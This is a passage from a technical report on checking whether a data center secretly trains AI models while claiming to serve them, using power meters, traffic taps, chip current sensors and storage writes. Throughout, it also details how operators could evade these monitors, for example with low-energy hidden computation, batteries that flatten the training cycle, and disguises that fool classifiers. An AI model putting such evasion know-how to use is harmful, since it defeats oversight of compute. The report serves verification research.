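The fixed part includes the energy used to read the prompts. With ten-token replies, this energy is spread over very few output tokens, which explains the 7.46 joules per token in the table. Lengthening the replies to 512 tokens cut the energy per token to 0.72 joules, although the whole batch used five times as much energy. Energy per token rises again for very long replies because the chip has to read stored results for all the earlier text at each step, and this store grows with the reply. Llama 3.1 8B needed more than four times as much energy per token for 8,192-token replies as for 128-token ones.

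Energy per token also depends on software and hardware. *TokenPowerBench* found that two serving programs built for speed used 25 to 40 percent less energy per token than a general-purpose one. The B200 used less energy than the H100 in 88 percent of Chung's comparisons at equal response speed. The median saving was 35 percent, but results ranged from 82 percent less energy to 53 percent more. In *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*, NVIDIA advertises up to 25 times the performance per watt for its GB300 racks compared with the H100's generation.

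Cooling has a smaller effect. *Cooling Matters* (2025) compares a liquid-cooled server with an air-cooled one, each with eight H100s. The liquid-cooled chips stayed between 41 and 50°C and the air-cooled ones between 54 and 72°C. Each liquid-cooled chip did 17 percent more operations per second, and the liquid-cooled server did more work per watt. The weather also makes a difference. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that the speed of its Llama 3 training run varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day.

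Some work, such as generating video, uses energy but produces no text tokens. One of the video models Chung and colleagues tested used 1.16 million joules for a single clip, about as much as the site in the worked example uses for a million tokens. A site that serves video needs a separate line for video energy in its energy balance.

The Uptime Institute notes in *The problem with energy per token* (2026) that the same AI cluster can deliver very different amounts of work depending on how its operator configures and uses it. Inspectors therefore can't apply one standard energy-per-token figure to every site. They need to know the model, chips, batch sizes and request lengths.

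With those details, energy use can be predicted fairly well. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) predicts it by counting a job's arithmetic and memory traffic and multiplying each by a published figure for energy per unit. On A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, the average error for serving was 3.4 percent on one chip and 6.8 percent on several. For training, it was 4.4 and 3.0 percent respectively. On another group's published measurements, the error rose to 9.5 percent.

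They also show that the inspector can't rely on how long a chip was busy, because jobs whose running times matched within 10 percent differed in energy use by a factor of up to 6.6. The inspector can't rely on the number of operations the model needs in theory either, because chips multiply numbers in blocks of fixed size and add zeros when a batch is too small to fill a block. In one case the chip carried out 64 times as many multiplications as the model needed, and the padding accounted for up to a fifth of the energy above idle.

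### What the comparison would catch

Suppose the operator of the site in the worked example serves 7 million tokens a second on 70 racks, reports that token count truthfully, and trains on the other 30 racks while calling them idle. If idle racks drew no power, the site would use 8.4 megawatts without the training, or 1.2 joules per token. The meter shows 12 megawatts, or 1.71 joules per token. An inspector who accepts anything up to 1.71 joules per token will miss the training. That limit is only 43 percent above the energy that serving actually uses, and energy per token for the same Qwen model on the same chip varied by more than twice that much between chat and problem solving.

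If the inspector can predict an honest operator's power use within 10 percent, close to the accuracy Karfakis and colleagues achieved on the other group's data, a dishonest operator could divert 0.84 megawatts without exceeding that margin. That would power seven racks, which could finish a prohibited run in about six days. An operator whose serving is 10 percent more efficient than predicted could divert twice as much power and finish in about three days. The real tolerance would have to be wider than 10 percent, because the average prediction error was 9.5 percent and many honest sites would differ from the prediction by more than that.

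An operator can also try to widen the tolerance by giving an innocent reason for high energy use. The obvious one is that it runs small batches, which give users faster replies but use more energy per token. Baker and colleagues suggest checking this explanation with customers, who can tell whether their replies arrive quickly. An inspector could also check by opening an ordinary account.

The comparison is much weaker when training replaces some of the reported inference. If the operator trains on 30 racks and still reports 10 million tokens a second, the meter shows 12 megawatts and the calculation gives 1.2 joules per token, the same as at an honest site. The falsely reported tokens account for the energy used in training, so the one-sided test, which detects only excess energy, does not flag it.

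This changes once another method has checked the token count. If random checks show that only 7 million tokens a second are genuine, 3.6 megawatts are unexplained, just as they would be if training had been added. Power metering therefore depends on replay or a similar method.

Training may also draw more power than the serving it replaces. On an H200, Vellaisamy and colleagues recorded about 559 watts while Llama 3.1 8B was mostly reading prompts, and 273 watts over requests that mostly involved generating text. Training's power draw is closer to that of reading prompts, so a site that replaced text generation with training could exceed its expected total. The operator could respond by slowing the chips or by claiming that its customers had sent longer prompts.

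An unusually low reading would suggest a different lie, that the operator had overstated its token count. If the site reported 10 million tokens a second while drawing 3 megawatts, it would be claiming 0.3 joules per token, and the inspector could ask how its chips achieved that. The operator might have invented the tokens while the chips sat idle. But an operator who invents tokens to hide training would probably keep the chips busy, so its energy per token could look normal.

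Relabelled training passes in every version of the test, because its tokens are real and take the usual amount of energy.

### How much computation a power reading can hide

All of these examples assume that a rack uses a fixed amount of energy whenever it works. An operator determined to cheat could hide more by choosing computations that use unusually little energy. Kimpson and colleagues calculate the largest amount of hidden computation on a single chip that a power reading can't rule out, as a share of what the chip could do in the same period. They call this share β.

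They assume a perfect meter, and they assume that the declared operations really ran. The operator controls everything else. Let D be the number of declared operations and H the number of hidden ones, with d and h the average energy each kind takes. With overhead O, the total energy is

E = dD + hH + O

The inspector sees only E and D. From experiments, the inspector knows that honest work costs between d₁ and d₂ per operation and that overhead lies between O₁ and O₂. Since an honest operator might happen to be at the top of both ranges, the inspector can't object to any total up to

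d₂D + O₂

A cheat has to keep E below this. Substituting the energy balance and solving for the hidden operations gives

H ≤ [(d₂ − d)D + (O₂ − O)] ÷ h

The operator can now make the right-hand side as large as possible by running the declared work at the lowest energy use, d₁, keeping overhead down to O₁, and choosing the hidden operations that use the least energy, h₁. The inspector still has to allow for the declared work using d₂. Each reduction therefore leaves room for more hidden work within the energy use the inspector has already agreed to accept.

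To express the result as a share of the chip's capacity, let M be the number of operations the chip could do in the period at full speed, and let u be the share D ÷ M that the declared work takes up. The energy limit on hidden work is then

u(d₂ − d₁) ÷ h₁ + (O₂ − O₁) ÷ (h₁M)

This limit rises with u. The more declared work there is, the more its uncertain cost can conceal.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. At full speed, the declared work occupies a share u of the period and leaves 1 − u free. Chips handle some number formats faster than others, so if the hidden operations run g times as fast as the declared ones, the capacity limit is

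(1 − u)g

β is the smaller of the two limits. One rises with u and the other falls, so the operator does best where they meet. Writing s for (d₂ − d₁) ÷ h₁ and b for the overhead term, they meet at

u = (g − b) ÷ (s + g), where β = g(s + b) ÷ (s + g)

β can be greater than 1, because M counts operations in the declared format and the hidden work may use a faster one. On a chip that is fully occupied by declared work, β is zero, since there is no time left for anything else.

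### Measurements on an A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on Nvidia's A100. To find how much energy declared work uses, they multiplied large tables of numbers in 60 ways, varying the number format, the numbers' values, and whether the chip fetched the numbers from nearby or distant memory. They report energy in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule.

Number format made the largest difference, with typical energy per operation differing by a factor of 13.5 between the most and least efficient formats. The values of the numbers changed the energy by a factor of 1.88, because a circuit uses energy when its bits flip, and multiplying zeros flips few of them. Memory location changed it by 4 percent, although the researchers expect a larger effect in work limited by memory speed.

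They then assume that the inspector can confirm the declared number format. In fp16, a common 16-bit format, an operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ. Without this check, the range would have been 0.79 to 19.5 pJ.

For overhead, they measured the chip's idle power in five states. It drew 62.9 watts when cold, before any software had loaded, and 96.2 watts immediately after heavy work. Allowing for a meter error of ±5 percent, the range is 41.2 watts wide.

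In a different experiment, the researchers measured the energy added by hidden work. They ran a fixed amount of declared work in a ten-second window, added varying amounts of extra work, and measured how much the total energy rose. This excludes the power the chip would have drawn anyway, which the declared work already accounts for. Multiplying zeros in int8, a format of 8-bit whole numbers, added 0.53 pJ per operation. To be cautious, they used the lower end of the statistical uncertainty, 0.51 pJ.

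According to Nvidia's specifications, the A100 does 312 trillion fp16 operations a second and twice as many in int8, so g is 2. The spread in declared cost gives s = 1.09 ÷ 0.51, or about 2.14. For the overhead term, int8 operations at 0.51 pJ and 312 trillion a second would add 159 watts, so b is 41.2 ÷ 159, or about 0.26. Putting these into the formula gives

β = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

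The worst case occurs when the declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity. In the remaining 58 percent of the time, the chip running at double speed could do 1.16 times the work it could have done in fp16 over the whole period. The power reading then adds nothing to what the inspector could work out from the free time alone.

A real cheat might not reach this upper limit, because it assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work can all use as little energy as possible at the same time, and that the chip reaches its advertised speed. At the speeds the researchers achieved themselves, the worst case falls to 0.91.

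They also tried to cheat in practice. In one run, the chip did a set amount of fp16 work on numbers that take a lot of energy to multiply, then sat idle until ten seconds were up. In the other, it did the same number of operations on numbers that take less energy and used the energy saved for hidden int8 work. The inspector would accept the second run if its energy was no more than three standard deviations above the average for the honest one. The most hidden work that passed, and only narrowly, was 41 percent of the chip's capacity, with declared work taking up 21.6 percent. The formula would have allowed 72 percent at that level of declared work.

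The true worst case for this chip and this kind of inspection is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. Both bounds favor the operator in one respect, because an operator serving real customers can't freely choose requests whose numbers take little electricity to process. An operator who invents the declared workload has more freedom to choose them.

### What would narrow the bound

Kimpson and colleagues consider several things an inspector might learn or assume besides the meter reading. Each row of the table includes all the conditions from the rows above it.

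| Added information or assumption | Main condition | Worst-case β |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter and declared number format | The declared work ran in that format | 1.16 |
| Inspector reruns the declared work | The inspector knows the operator's clock speed and memory use, and the two sides' chips differ by about 0.05 pJ per operation | 0.34 |
| Hidden work resembles a real transformer | Each hidden operation costs at least 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
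| Narrower range for overhead | The chip is never cold during the period | 0.059 |

Rerunning the declared work helps because the inspector can measure its energy use directly instead of allowing for the whole range from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. The inspector's chip will still differ slightly from the operator's. Measurements on three more A100s were within 2 or 3 percent of the original's, which would give a β of about 0.29 to 0.32. The researchers allow for a somewhat larger difference and get a β of 0.34. For a chip from a different manufacturer, they suggest a gap of 0.2 pJ, which would give a β of about 0.54.

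The inspector also has to know how fast the operator's chip was running. Chips need a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. An operation takes about 1.5 times as much energy at 10 percent above the middle voltage as at 10 percent below it. If the inspector reruns the work at a different clock speed from the operator's, the measured energy doesn't apply to the operator's run. If the inspector doesn't know the clock speed, rerunning the work leaves β at about 1, hardly better than checking the format.

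No deployable method can yet supply that information. The chip could report its own clock speed, but the inspector would have to trust hardware that the operator controls. A facility could agree to lock its chips at one speed, but someone would still have to check that it had. An antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock from the radio waves the circuits emit. Kimpson and colleagues find this promising but leave it for later work. Until one of these methods is ready, 0.34 and the lower figures describe what inspectors might achieve in the future.

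The largest improvement in the table comes from assuming that the hidden work is useful. Multiplying zeros uses very little energy but computes nothing useful. The researchers therefore converted a layer of Pythia-6.9B, a trained language model, to int8 and ran it on real text. In two arrangements, this added 2.54 and 3.21 pJ per operation, about five or six times as much as multiplying zeros. If all useful hidden work uses at least 2.54 pJ per operation, the same spare energy is enough for only a fifth as many operations, and β falls from 0.34 to 0.071.

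That assumption could fail if someone designed a training method around arithmetic that uses less energy. The researchers say that two arrangements of one layer do not set a minimum for all useful computation. Their milder alternative is to assume that hidden training uses a 16-bit format, because training a leading model in int8 isn't practical. This gives a β of 0.66 with the meter and format check alone, or 0.23 if the inspector can also rerun the declared work at a known clock speed. The two assumptions can't be combined, since the Pythia measurements apply to int8.

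The last step is more secure. A chip that is working throughout the period can't be cold, so the inspector can leave the coldest readings out of the overhead range. This narrows the range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and lowers β to 0.059. Overhead still accounts for about 70 percent of what remains. A trusted sensor that measured overhead directly would reduce β to 0.030.

### From one chip to a data center

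These figures come from one chip model, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. The formula applies to any chip, but newer ones would need their own measurements. The experiments also ran on a computing service that did not let the researchers set the clock speed, so the voltage figure of 1.5 is an estimate from the literature. An operator who can change the speed may have a wider range of energy use to exploit than the researchers measured.

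The energy readings came from a counter inside the chip, whose accuracy Nvidia doesn't publish. This was acceptable in a laboratory where nobody was cheating, but an inspector would use a separate meter on the power cable. That meter would have its own error and would also pick up losses in power conversion and cooling, which would increase β. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* uses an external probe on an H200, but the probe recorded current without voltage, and the study was designed to identify what kind of work the chip was doing, so it doesn't replace the missing energy measurements.

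Baker and colleagues note that a few standard electricity meters could cover a whole data center, but inspectors would then have to subtract the energy used by everything except the AI chips. According to Chung and colleagues, the chips use only 50 to 70 percent of the total. If the other equipment at the worked site used 3 megawatts and the inspector's estimate of it was off by 10 percent, the error would equal the power used by two and a half racks. Metering every chip would avoid most of this error but might require redesigning the servers to fit thousands of sensors. Baker and colleagues suggest metering the power units that feed each server as one possible compromise.

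Inspectors would also have to look for cables that bypass the meters and for unmetered backup generators. Cooling offers a rough check, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat that the site has to remove.

Nobody has yet worked out β for a whole facility. Multiplying the result for one chip by the number of chips would be wrong, because the operator decides how to divide the declared work among them. Some chips might be fully occupied with declared work, while others run at the level that hides the most work. Different chips may also suit different jobs.

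Baker and colleagues give an example of two servers that use the same amount of energy. The first can do either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B with that energy, and the second can do either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 units of each job and says that each server did the job it is worse at. Each server actually did the job it is better at, so they produced 200 units of each and half the work went undeclared. The energy readings would still match the declaration. Baker and colleagues would require operators to assign jobs to servers in the most efficient way, or close to it, so that an operator could not explain its energy use by claiming a wasteful assignment.

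Total energy also doesn't show when the site used power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses that timing to distinguish training from serving in simulated power readings. The timing shows what kind of work ran, but not how much.

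## Comparing the timing of power draw with network traffic

An operator who replaces serving with training can keep the site's total electricity use normal. Keeping its moment-to-moment power draw normal is harder, because training and serving draw power in different patterns.

The chips in a large training run compute at the same time, then pause together to exchange gradients, typically about once a second. They do little arithmetic during the exchange, so their power draw drops. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for training racks, gives the example of a cluster that draws 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. Power draw drops for longer when a run saves a copy of its weights. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded the power draw of 1,788 fine-tuning runs (further training of an existing model) ten times a second and found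 that it dropped to a low plateau at each save.

The power used to serve a model depends on when users send requests. Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026) report in *From Servers to Sites* that prefill draws 80 to 90 percent of a chip's rated power and decode 40 to 60 percent. They recorded an H100 answering occasional requests, and each large change in its power coincided with a request starting or finishing. With many users, these changes come at irregular times and partly cancel out across a site.

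### Checking whether power follows requests

A network tap shows when requests enter and replies leave, so an inspector can estimate how many requests are in progress. If the chips are serving those requests, power draw should rise and fall with that number. The inspector could check this over a day, over a few minutes or second by second.

Wilkins and colleagues simulated a day at a site with 240 servers, using request records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Power and requests both peaked in the afternoon, and power fell toward its idle level overnight. Power tracked requests only loosely, because it does not rise in proportion to them and requests sometimes wait in a queue.

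Power readings taken at night could expose training hidden by cover traffic at the worked site. Wang and colleagues measured 121 watts for an H200 with a model loaded but no requests, about 17 percent of its 700-watt limit. This example assumes that the site's racks behave similarly, that power above idle is proportional to traffic, and that traffic at 4 a.m. is 30 percent of its peak. Without hidden training, a site that draws 12 megawatts at the peak would draw about 5.0 at night. If 30 racks train around the clock while cover traffic follows the daily pattern, the site would still draw 12 megawatts at the peak, but 7.1 at night. The operator could say that the extra 2.1 megawatts went to bulk jobs that customers had scheduled overnight. The inspector could then look for those jobs in the traffic and pick some for replay.

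For shorter periods, the work of Wang and colleagues comes closest to the proposed test. They predict a chip's power as

power = idle power + range × 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here z rises with the number of requests in progress, their length, and the size of the model. The range is about 604 watts on an H200. After being fitted to 253 recordings, the formula had a median error of 2.3 percent over two-minute periods on irregular traffic kept out of the fit. In 27 replays of recorded request traffic, predicted and measured power had a median second-by-second correlation of 0.83. The requests therefore accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in power in a typical replay.

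The servers were honest, and the researchers took the number of requests from the servers' own logs. An inspector at the boundary would have to work out that number from packets, and might not be able to tell which packets belong to the same request if many requests share an encrypted connection.

The formula also implies that the test works poorly at a busy site. Near a chip's power limit, extra requests make users wait longer but hardly increase power, so there is little variation to compare. Combining many servers also reduces the variation. In the simulation by Wilkins and colleagues, the standard deviation of power was 58 percent of the average for one server but 13 percent for the whole site. Second-by-second comparisons would therefore probably need a separate meter and tap for each rack or small group of racks. Mixture-of-experts models add uncertainty. The same researchers' energy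 predictions were off by about 11 percent for two such models, compared with less than 5 percent for ordinary ones.

Correlation alone would also miss a constant load. Averaged over minutes, 30 racks of added training draw a steady 3.6 megawatts, which raises the whole power curve without changing its correlation with traffic. The inspector therefore has to check the level of power draw as well, so the uncertainty about how much energy honest serving needs applies here too. An operator can also read its own meters and time its cover traffic to match its power draw. As with total energy, the comparison is much stronger once replay has confirmed that the traffic is genuine.

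Nobody appears to have published a test that compares metered power with traffic at the boundary of a real data center. Such a test would need a meter and a tap that cover the same racks, with clocks that agree to within a fraction of a second. Researchers would have to record several honest sites for weeks to learn how much mismatch is normal. They could then replace known amounts of serving with training, with and without cover traffic, and count how often the comparison detects the change. The fingerprinting device that Cankaya and colleagues propose would complicate a second-by-second comparison because it releases packets on a fixed schedule, so it would have to record each packet's arrival time before delaying it.

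### Finding the training cycle with one meter

An inspector can also look for the training cycle in the power curve alone. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues published a method that uses a single meter on the whole facility.

The cycle doesn't keep perfect time. One slow or overheated chip delays all the others, which can change the length of the cycle for seconds or hours, and a test that looks for one fixed frequency then loses it. The researchers borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy for following a faint tone as its pitch drifts. They divide a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, and measure how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. A program then chooses one frequency in each frame to get the highest possible score:

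score = (total strength − total penalty for changing frequency) ÷ number of frames

Strength is the logarithm of the ratio between the fluctuation at the chosen frequency and the median fluctuation in that frame. Training scores high because its fluctuation stays strong and its frequency changes slowly. Serving also produces strong fluctuations, but their frequency jumps around, so the penalties for following them keep the score low. The inspector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold that only 1 percent of simulated serving sites exceed.

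When the simulated operator hid nothing, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs, even when the cycle drifted widely. A fixed-frequency test caught 98 percent when the cycle was steady but only 23 percent when it drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to about a third. It fell just as far when each reading covered a full second, because the high and low parts of a one-second cycle then cancel out.

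Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in total. The method detected at least 95 percent of recordings at 43 of them. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle hid most recordings, and its strongest form hid 73 percent.

A training run lasts much longer than five minutes, so an inspector can combine many recordings. Treating each one separately would cause about three false alarms a day at an honest site, since a day contains 288 five-minute periods. The researchers instead calculate p for each period, which is roughly the share of simulated recordings from honest sites that score at least as high. They convert p into a factor,

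1 ÷ (2√p)

and multiply the factors together as the day goes on. A period with p = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, and one with p = 1 halves it. An alarm follows when the total passes 1,000, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at about 0.1 percent however long the inspector watches. Against the strongest disguise, this procedure caught 44 percent of runs within an hour and 87 percent within a day. Nearly all the remaining runs would escape it indefinitely, because their scores were too close to those of an honest site.

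Varying the work in this way makes training less efficient. In an experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, the strongest disguise needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same result, or 81 percent more after the researchers tuned the training settings. Another version needed 267 percent more, and the combined test took no more than six hours to detect every simulated run that used it. Nobody knows whether large models would lose as much efficiency. At the example site, 93 percent more computation would lengthen a prohibited run on 30 racks from 32 hours to about 62, a delay that a determined operator might accept.

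All the detection rates come from simulated power curves. The training part of the simulation uses published measurements, but nobody could test it in detail because facility-scale recordings are proprietary. The serving part is the researchers' own model, which they haven't checked against real recordings. In most simulations, a single workload took 90 percent of the AI power, which makes the cycle easier to see than if the workload used 30 of 100 racks. In a separate set, though, the method still found every run when training's share of the load fell to 20 percent.

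### Other periodic loads, batteries and irregular training

A regular cycle in a site's power curve can have causes other than training. Kimpson and colleagues found that an A100's own power control causes fluctuations at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second whenever its load varies. Servers that handle only prefill, or that work through a large batch of stored requests, may also repeat the same steps at regular intervals. Wang and colleagues observed a cycle in ordinary serving when they kept a constant number of requests in progress. Requests that had started together finished together, and new ones replaced them all at once.

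Inspectors could keep a list of each site's power cycles not caused by training, as gravitational-wave researchers do for noise from their instruments. An operator who knew the list could hide training by shifting its power cycle to one of those frequencies. Traffic data might help detect this, since replies to requests that finish together should leave in bursts. If power draw cycles but traffic doesn't, the operator would have to explain the cycle some other way.

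A battery between the chips and the meter can remove the cycle from the meter's readings by supplying power while the chips compute and recharging while they communicate. EasyRider's power supply spreads changes that take milliseconds over thirty seconds or more, which would flatten a one-second cycle. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a working 10-kilowatt unit built from $3,500 of parts. Twelve of these would match the full draw of a 120-kilowatt rack for $42,000, about 2 percent of the cost of 72 chips at the H100 price given earlier. The cost of parts would therefore not deter an operator, although *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes high-performance smoothing with large battery systems as an open challenge.

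Such batteries aren't necessarily evidence of cheating, because honest operators may also have to install smoothing equipment. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) points to grid-connection requirements that would limit how much a data center's demand may oscillate. Some smoothing requires no equipment. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying the start of some training jobs by a few seconds so that their cycles partly cancel out.

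Kimpson and colleagues would put a meter between the battery and the chips, where the cycle is still visible. A meter on the battery would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training. But EasyRider and Jensen's unit both sit in the racks, so inspectors would need meters inside each rack instead of one on the building's main cable.

Some training would go undetected because its cycle is too slow or too irregular. Kimpson and colleagues search only above 0.3 cycles a second. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) gives a range of 0.05 to 1 cycle a second for large training runs, and *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) puts the main fluctuation at about 0.05, or one cycle every 20 seconds. Longer frames could extend the search to slower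 cycles, but Kimpson and colleagues haven't tested this. They also exclude training in which the chips don't work in step, since it may have no regular cycle.

### Sensors on individual chips

A sensor on each chip can record much faster changes than a facility meter, and it works without thousands of chips pausing together. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, at 10 million readings a second. A classifier, which is software that learns categories from labelled examples, sorted the recordings into training, serving and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not learned from. Training was easiest to recognize when the chip updated the weights, because memory speed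 limits this step and the power briefly dips.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that chips already report once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic between the chip and the rest of the computer. Their classifier was 98.2 percent accurate across nine types of chip. These readings need no extra sensors, but an operator could forge them unless special hardware prevented it.

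Both classifiers do worse against disguises that were not among their examples. The hardest disguise for Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier mixes small amounts of training into serving. The classifier detected it 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model, and adding a rule that checks for the dip raised this to at least 98 percent. The four disguises the pair tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds, playing attacker and defender. In the last round, the attacker could study the classifier's inner workings, and the improved classifier detected 43 to 87 percent of the new disguises before it had examples of them and 100 percent afterwards. It also caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training across several chips, which matters more for large runs.

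*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, which Kimpson published in November 2026, reports how Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier performed on recordings from a different study. The false alarms on honest prefill mentioned earlier came from the version trained on disguised workloads. The version trained without them mislabelled only 2.4 percent of the prefill, but it missed all of the training in a run where training and serving shared the chip.

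Kimpson's own method compares recordings of current with reference recordings of declared work, and needs no examples of training. It scores five-second stretches of a recording by how unusual they are, and raises an alarm when three out of five overlapping stretches exceed a threshold. The study recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The method found all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared serving, with a median delay of three seconds, although the shortest episodes lasted only about five seconds.

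One false alarm occurred in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for all but 28 minutes, so the result is weak evidence about busy servers. No false alarms occurred in those 28 minutes, but that is consistent with a true rate of up to about six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 800 an hour at the 7,200-chip site in the worked example. Inspectors would need a rule for which alarms to investigate, perhaps those that many chips raise at the same time.

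The method depends on two sets of reference recordings. The first teaches the software what declared work looks like, and the second sets the alarm threshold. If both sets lack some kind of declared work, the false alarms make the problem obvious. When idle time was missing from both, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. But when idle time was missing only from the first set, the idle time in the second looked so unusual that it raised the threshold, and the method missed all 188 episodes without giving any false alarms.

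The same silent failure occurs if the reference recordings contain training, which is the weakness described earlier. When training made up about 5 percent of the recordings used to set the threshold, the method completely missed one kind of hidden training. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and later test the system with training they ran themselves. Their test training would have to resemble the hidden kind, because the contaminated system still detected more than 99 percent of ordinary, undisguised training.

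The recordings also have to cover several days. In a smaller check using a reference made in a single session, the method flagged 29 percent of honest decode from other days, compared with 11 percent from the same run. A company that serves many models would need recordings of each kind of work it declares, and Kimpson did not test how well the method works with many kinds.

### Estimating the size of a training run

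An agreement that permits small training runs also requires an estimate of a run's size, which the cycle in the power curve does not provide. An experiment on two linked Nvidia V100s, which are older chips, tested whether power, memory activity and traffic between the chips could together be used to estimate the number of operations. The experimenter ran 88 training configurations ten times each, fitted a formula to two thirds of them, and used it to predict the number of operations in the rest.

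With all three measurements, the median error was 15.1 percent. Using power alone reduced it to 12.9 percent. A small neural network that used all three reduced it to 10.4 percent but was the easiest version to fool. The most effective disguise raised the median error to about 25 percent, and in the worst case the estimate was 41 percent too low. With an error that large, a run of 1.7×10²⁴ operations would appear to be within the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴. Short pauses also made the monitoring program count one run as four separate ones.

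Internal traffic may be more useful for telling training from serving than for measuring a run's size, because every configuration in this experiment was training and exchanged gradients between chips. Rahman and Tajdari attribute part of their success with several chips to the distinctive communication between the chips. In a large cluster, the dips in power and the bursts of gradient traffic come from the same pauses, so an inspector with taps on the internal links could check whether the dips and bursts coincide. An operator who used batteries to hide the dips would still have to explain the regular bursts.

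## Comparing storage and memory activity with claimed serving

A battery can hide a training run's regular power swings from a meter, but the run still has to store a large amount of data. Serving stores less data, and of a different kind. An inspector who knew what a site held in memory and how much it wrote to disk could compare both with what serving the declared tokens would require.

### What serving and training hold

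A serving rack holds the model's fixed weights and temporary intermediate results for each conversation (the KV cache), and it may write logs. Training reads text from disk and, for each weight, keeps a high-precision copy and running averages of past gradients, together called the optimizer state. The run periodically saves the weights and optimizer state in a checkpoint so that it can restart after a fault. According to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a run can't restart properly without the optimizer state.

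Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, count 14 bytes per parameter in a full checkpoint: two for the working weights and 12 for the optimizer state. The checkpoint sizes used in MLPerf Storage, an industry benchmark, are similar. OpenSFS (2026) lists 912 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters, or 13 bytes per parameter. Lucid Computing gives a range from 8 bytes for an aggressive low-precision method to 16 bytes for a conventional one.

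Lucid estimates that a leading current model has 6 trillion parameters. Serving it at one byte per parameter takes 6 terabytes, which fits in the 13.5 terabytes of GPU memory in one rack. Training it takes 48 to 96 terabytes, the GPU memory of four to eight racks. Each checkpoint is 84 terabytes at 14 bytes per parameter.

The training text is much smaller. Lucid assumes that such a model uses 400 billion parameters per token, and training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A run of 10²⁴ operations would therefore read about 420 billion tokens, or 1.7 terabytes of text. With average prompts, customers at the worked site send that much text in under an hour and a half, so inspectors would learn little from the volume of data read, at least for a model trained on text.

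### Checkpoints and the writes expected from declared tokens

Suppose again that the site reports 10 million output tokens a second and secretly trains on 30 of its 100 racks. The table compares the training checkpoints with data an honest site might write to storage. It assumes hourly checkpoints and, for illustration, 50 kilobytes of context per token.

| Activity | Terabytes written per day |
|---|---|
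| Logging every answer | 3.5 |
| Logging every prompt and answer | 35 |
| Hourly checkpoints, 671 billion parameters | 225 |
| Copying an updated 6-trillion-parameter model to every rack once a day | 600 |
| Hourly checkpoints, 6 trillion parameters | 2,000 |
| Saving the context of every output token | 43,000 |

If the site wrote only logs, hourly checkpoints of the larger model would multiply its writes by nearly 60. Checkpoints stand out much less when a site also saves context. Providers now keep prompt caches on disk as well as in memory, which *HBF Sucks?* (2026) describes as standard practice. *SARIA* (2026) explains that a server that saves all newly computed context writes in proportion to the tokens it processes. But an operator can also save none of it, since, as *Gandalf* (2026) points out, a server can always recompute context. Two honest sites with the same token count could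 therefore write 35 and 43,000 terabytes a day, and the writes from a checkpointing run would be too small to stand out against that difference.

To narrow the range, inspectors could ask the operator to declare which context it saves, and could compare reads with writes. DeepSeek's service counts the tokens it serves from its disk cache, and those tokens should correspond to data read back from the drives. *HBF Sucks?* reports that most reuse happens within minutes, with some after tens of minutes. A training run, by contrast, rarely reads a checkpoint unless something has failed. But honest operators also save context that is never reused, so a large volume of unread data would give inspectors reason to question the operator but not to accuse it.

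Honest model updates can also look like training. Each update sends 6 terabytes to each rack, a far larger version of the loading burst that Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured. At Lucid's cap of 125 megabytes a second, loading the large model would take more than 13 hours, so an operator that updates often would want an exemption. Inspectors could allow one only for weights that match an approved fingerprint.

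Retrieval databases, which find documents for a model to read, keep drives busy without any training. StorageReview reports that the fastest such system in the latest MLPerf Storage round answered 57,620 queries a second. Customer fine-tuning is harder to separate because it is training, with optimizer state and checkpoints, although the common method LoRA keeps both small by training only a small set of added weights. The operator would have to declare these jobs individually and ideally run them on separate racks.

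### How few checkpoints a cheat needs

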